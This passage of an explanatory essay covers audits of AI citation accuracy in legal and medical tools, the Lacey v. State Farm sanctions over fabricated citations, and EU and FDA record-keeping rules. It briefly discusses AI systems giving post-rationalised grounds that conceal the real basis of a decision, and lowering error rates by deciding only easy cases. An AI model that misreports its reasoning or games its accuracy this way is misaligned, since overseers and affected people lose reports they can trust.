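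On a separate set of 200 conversations, the retrained program put the right article first in 79.2% of the relevant turns, up from 69.4%. The share of conversations in which every turn was correct rose only from 86.5% to 88.5%, a gain of four conversations. Using past mistakes to retrain the model that makes the final choice instead raised that share to 90.5%, and making both changes raised it to 92.5%. A log of each step can thus help engineers find the weak step, whether or not a customer would find the log convincing.

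### Commercial legal research tools

The best-known independent audit, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), used 202 questions to test three tools that search legal databases before answering. The tools' makers had promised reliable citations. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The researchers registered the questions publicly in advance, so they couldn't select those that the tools got wrong.

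- General research (80 questions): legal doctrines, the holdings of cases and bar exam problems.
- Place and time (70): disagreements between courts, overturned cases and recent changes.
- False premises (22): questions that rest on a mistaken view of the law.
- Factual recall (30): simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

Legally trained graders then judged each answer by hand. An answer was "incorrect" if it contained anything false. A correct answer was "misgrounded" if it cited a source that didn't support it, and "ungrounded" if it cited nothing for its key claims. Magesh and colleagues counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete. An accurate answer to only part of the question counted as correct.

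The figures below are percentages. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without search. Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI hallucinated on a similar share of all questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave few complete answers, and nearly half of those were false or badly cited. It searches practice guides written by the company's lawyers rather than the general body of case law, which helps explain why it left so many questions unanswered.

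Many of the errors involved real cases. Lexis+ AI described an old California rule on searching cars as still in force and cited the decision that had overturned it. A program that checked only whether the cited case existed would not have caught this error. Westlaw's tool reported several holdings as the opposite of what the court had decided, and in one answer it attributed a company's announcement to the judge.

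One of Westlaw's safeguards may have made some errors harder to find. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the text first, then added citations and left out any to cases that Westlaw's database marked as bad law. If so, the safeguard removed the citation that could have alerted a lawyer but left the false statement.

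These rates describe products from the spring of 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards. The questions deliberately included known weak points, so the rates don't estimate how often a lawyer would meet an error in ordinary work. No lawyers answered the same questions, so there is no human error rate for comparison. The grading seems fairly reliable, since an additional grader who did not see the original labels agreed with 85.4% of them on a sample of 48 answers.

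The audit also shows how much outsiders depend on vendors for access. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool and granted it only after Magesh and colleagues published their first results.

### Medical answers with sources

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a program called SourceCheckup for a larger audit in medicine. An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), describes the method. A model writes a question from a medical reference text, the model under test answers it with sources, and a judge model checks whether the sources support each statement. In the earlier version, the judge agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

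The 2025 audit covered seven models, 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one. If unsupported statements occurred independently at that rate, only about 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported, so the unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain answers. This could make it easier for a verifier to set those answers aside.

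Searching the web before answering can fix broken links, but a working link shows only that the source exists. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, four of the five models in the earlier version gave a significant share of links that didn't work, and the problem disappeared when the model searched first. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose.

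A newer test suggests better models haven't removed the problem. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* examined how models judge the risk of bias in medical studies (the chance that a study's methods distorted its results). About 60–65% of the judgments had explicit support in the documents. GPT-5 did best, at 64.3%, and the much older GPT-3.5 was only modestly worse. Support was often missing even when the model's judgment matched a human's. The test looked for support with a search program that matches words, so it may have missed passages with different wording.

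Restricting a tool to reputable sources may not make its answers better than a general model's. The review *OpenEvidence* lists licensing deals between the widely used medical tool of that name and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *JAMA* journals, Cochrane and others. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* that compared OpenEvidence and a similar product, UpToDate Expert AI, with advanced versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The general models did better overall on a test of 500 exam questions, 500 clinical scenarios and 100 real queries from practice. Experts ranked the advice on the real queries without knowing which system wrote it.

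OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and of "irredeemable" flaws in their method. Even if the result holds, it concerns the quality of the advice, not whether the citations support it. A doctor might still prefer a slightly weaker answer that she can trace to a known journal, provided the journal supports it.

### Two law firms and a corrected brief

*Lacey v. State Farm General Insurance Company* shows how professionals can miss false citations. Two law firms represented the person suing the insurer. A special master appointed by the federal court in Los Angeles to manage part of the case described what happened in a May 2025 order.

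A lawyer at one firm used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to outline a brief, then sent the outline to another firm, which put the material into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist.

The special master noticed the two missing cases and asked about them. The firm sent a corrected brief without those two citations, but about half a dozen other errors remained. The lawyers had fixed only the errors he flagged, as a refinement loop does when its verifier has low recall. The special master wrote that the brief had at first persuaded him and that he had nearly relied on the false authorities in an order. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

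The case shows that a brief can pass through several qualified people without any of them verifying it, since each may assume that somebody else has. It doesn't show which of the three tools produced the invented citations, or how often this happens.

### What the law asks of the record

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, and those that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance. Systems that handle property claims, such as the one for the flooded cellar, are not on the list.

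An amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the main duties under the EU AI Act, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

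The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, but the law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it.

| Requirement | What a stored evidence chain contributes | What else is necessary |
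|---|---|---|
| EU, logging (Article 12): the system automatically records events throughout its life | The stated grounds for each decision | Times, versions, faults and other events |
| EU, information for deployers (Article 13): organisations that use the system can interpret its output and know its accuracy | Help with interpreting a particular output | Measured accuracy and the conditions in which the system is likely to fail |
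| EU, explanation (Article 86): people whom certain decisions seriously affect can learn the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The main elements, if the chain is complete | The AI's role, including whether a person reviewed or changed its output |
| US, FDA condition: clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves | The reasons and sources, if the chain is complete and the sources are open to the clinician | The software's method and limits, and enough time to check |

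A stored evidence chain doesn't fully meet any of these demands by itself. It comes closest to satisfying the FDA condition and the right to an explanation, which both concern individual decisions. The fuller record that Moghaddam proposes, with model versions and human edits, would cover much of what the logging duty requires. No record of individual decisions can supply an accuracy figure by itself, because measuring accuracy requires comparing the decisions with the correct ones.

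Post-rationalised grounds are a harder case because neither Article 86 nor the FDA condition expressly requires the stated grounds to be the ones that produced the output. The Act does require "clear and meaningful" explanations, and a court might well decide that an explanation that conceals the real ground is not meaningful. The FDA condition is easier to satisfy with such grounds, since a clinician can check a recommendation against a guideline without knowing how the software arrived at it. However, clinicians may not make that check, or may miss errors when they do.

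### The missing error rates

Neither operator's report shows how often a decision that has passed every check is wrong, which is what an organisation choosing one of these systems would most want to know. Magesh and colleagues likewise found that the legal vendors had published no clear evidence for their claims.

The seller-appeal system comes closest. It decided 132 of its first 136 production cases and asked for more information in the other four. The senior reviewer disagreed with one of the 132 decisions. This result reflects only one reviewer's judgment over a few weeks of cases, and it doesn't show whether the stated grounds were right.

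To measure the error rate, an operator could take a random sample of released decisions and have qualified people decide the same cases from the files and the full rules, without seeing the system's answer or its trace. These reviewers could then check whether the trace is supported and complete. Appeals are a poor substitute because people whose invalid claims the insurer paid have no reason to appeal, and people who received a convincing but wrong refusal may not realise they could win.

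The sample can be fairly small. If reviewers found no errors in 300 randomly chosen decisions, the operator could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. At the 3.6% error rate in the earlier example of an insurer's verifier, reviewers would expect to find about 11 errors.

The operator would also have to publish how many cases the system handed over or left unanswered, because a system can lower its error rate by deciding only the easy ones. The operator should state the model version and the date with the result, and repeat the test whenever the model, the rules or the mix of cases changes.
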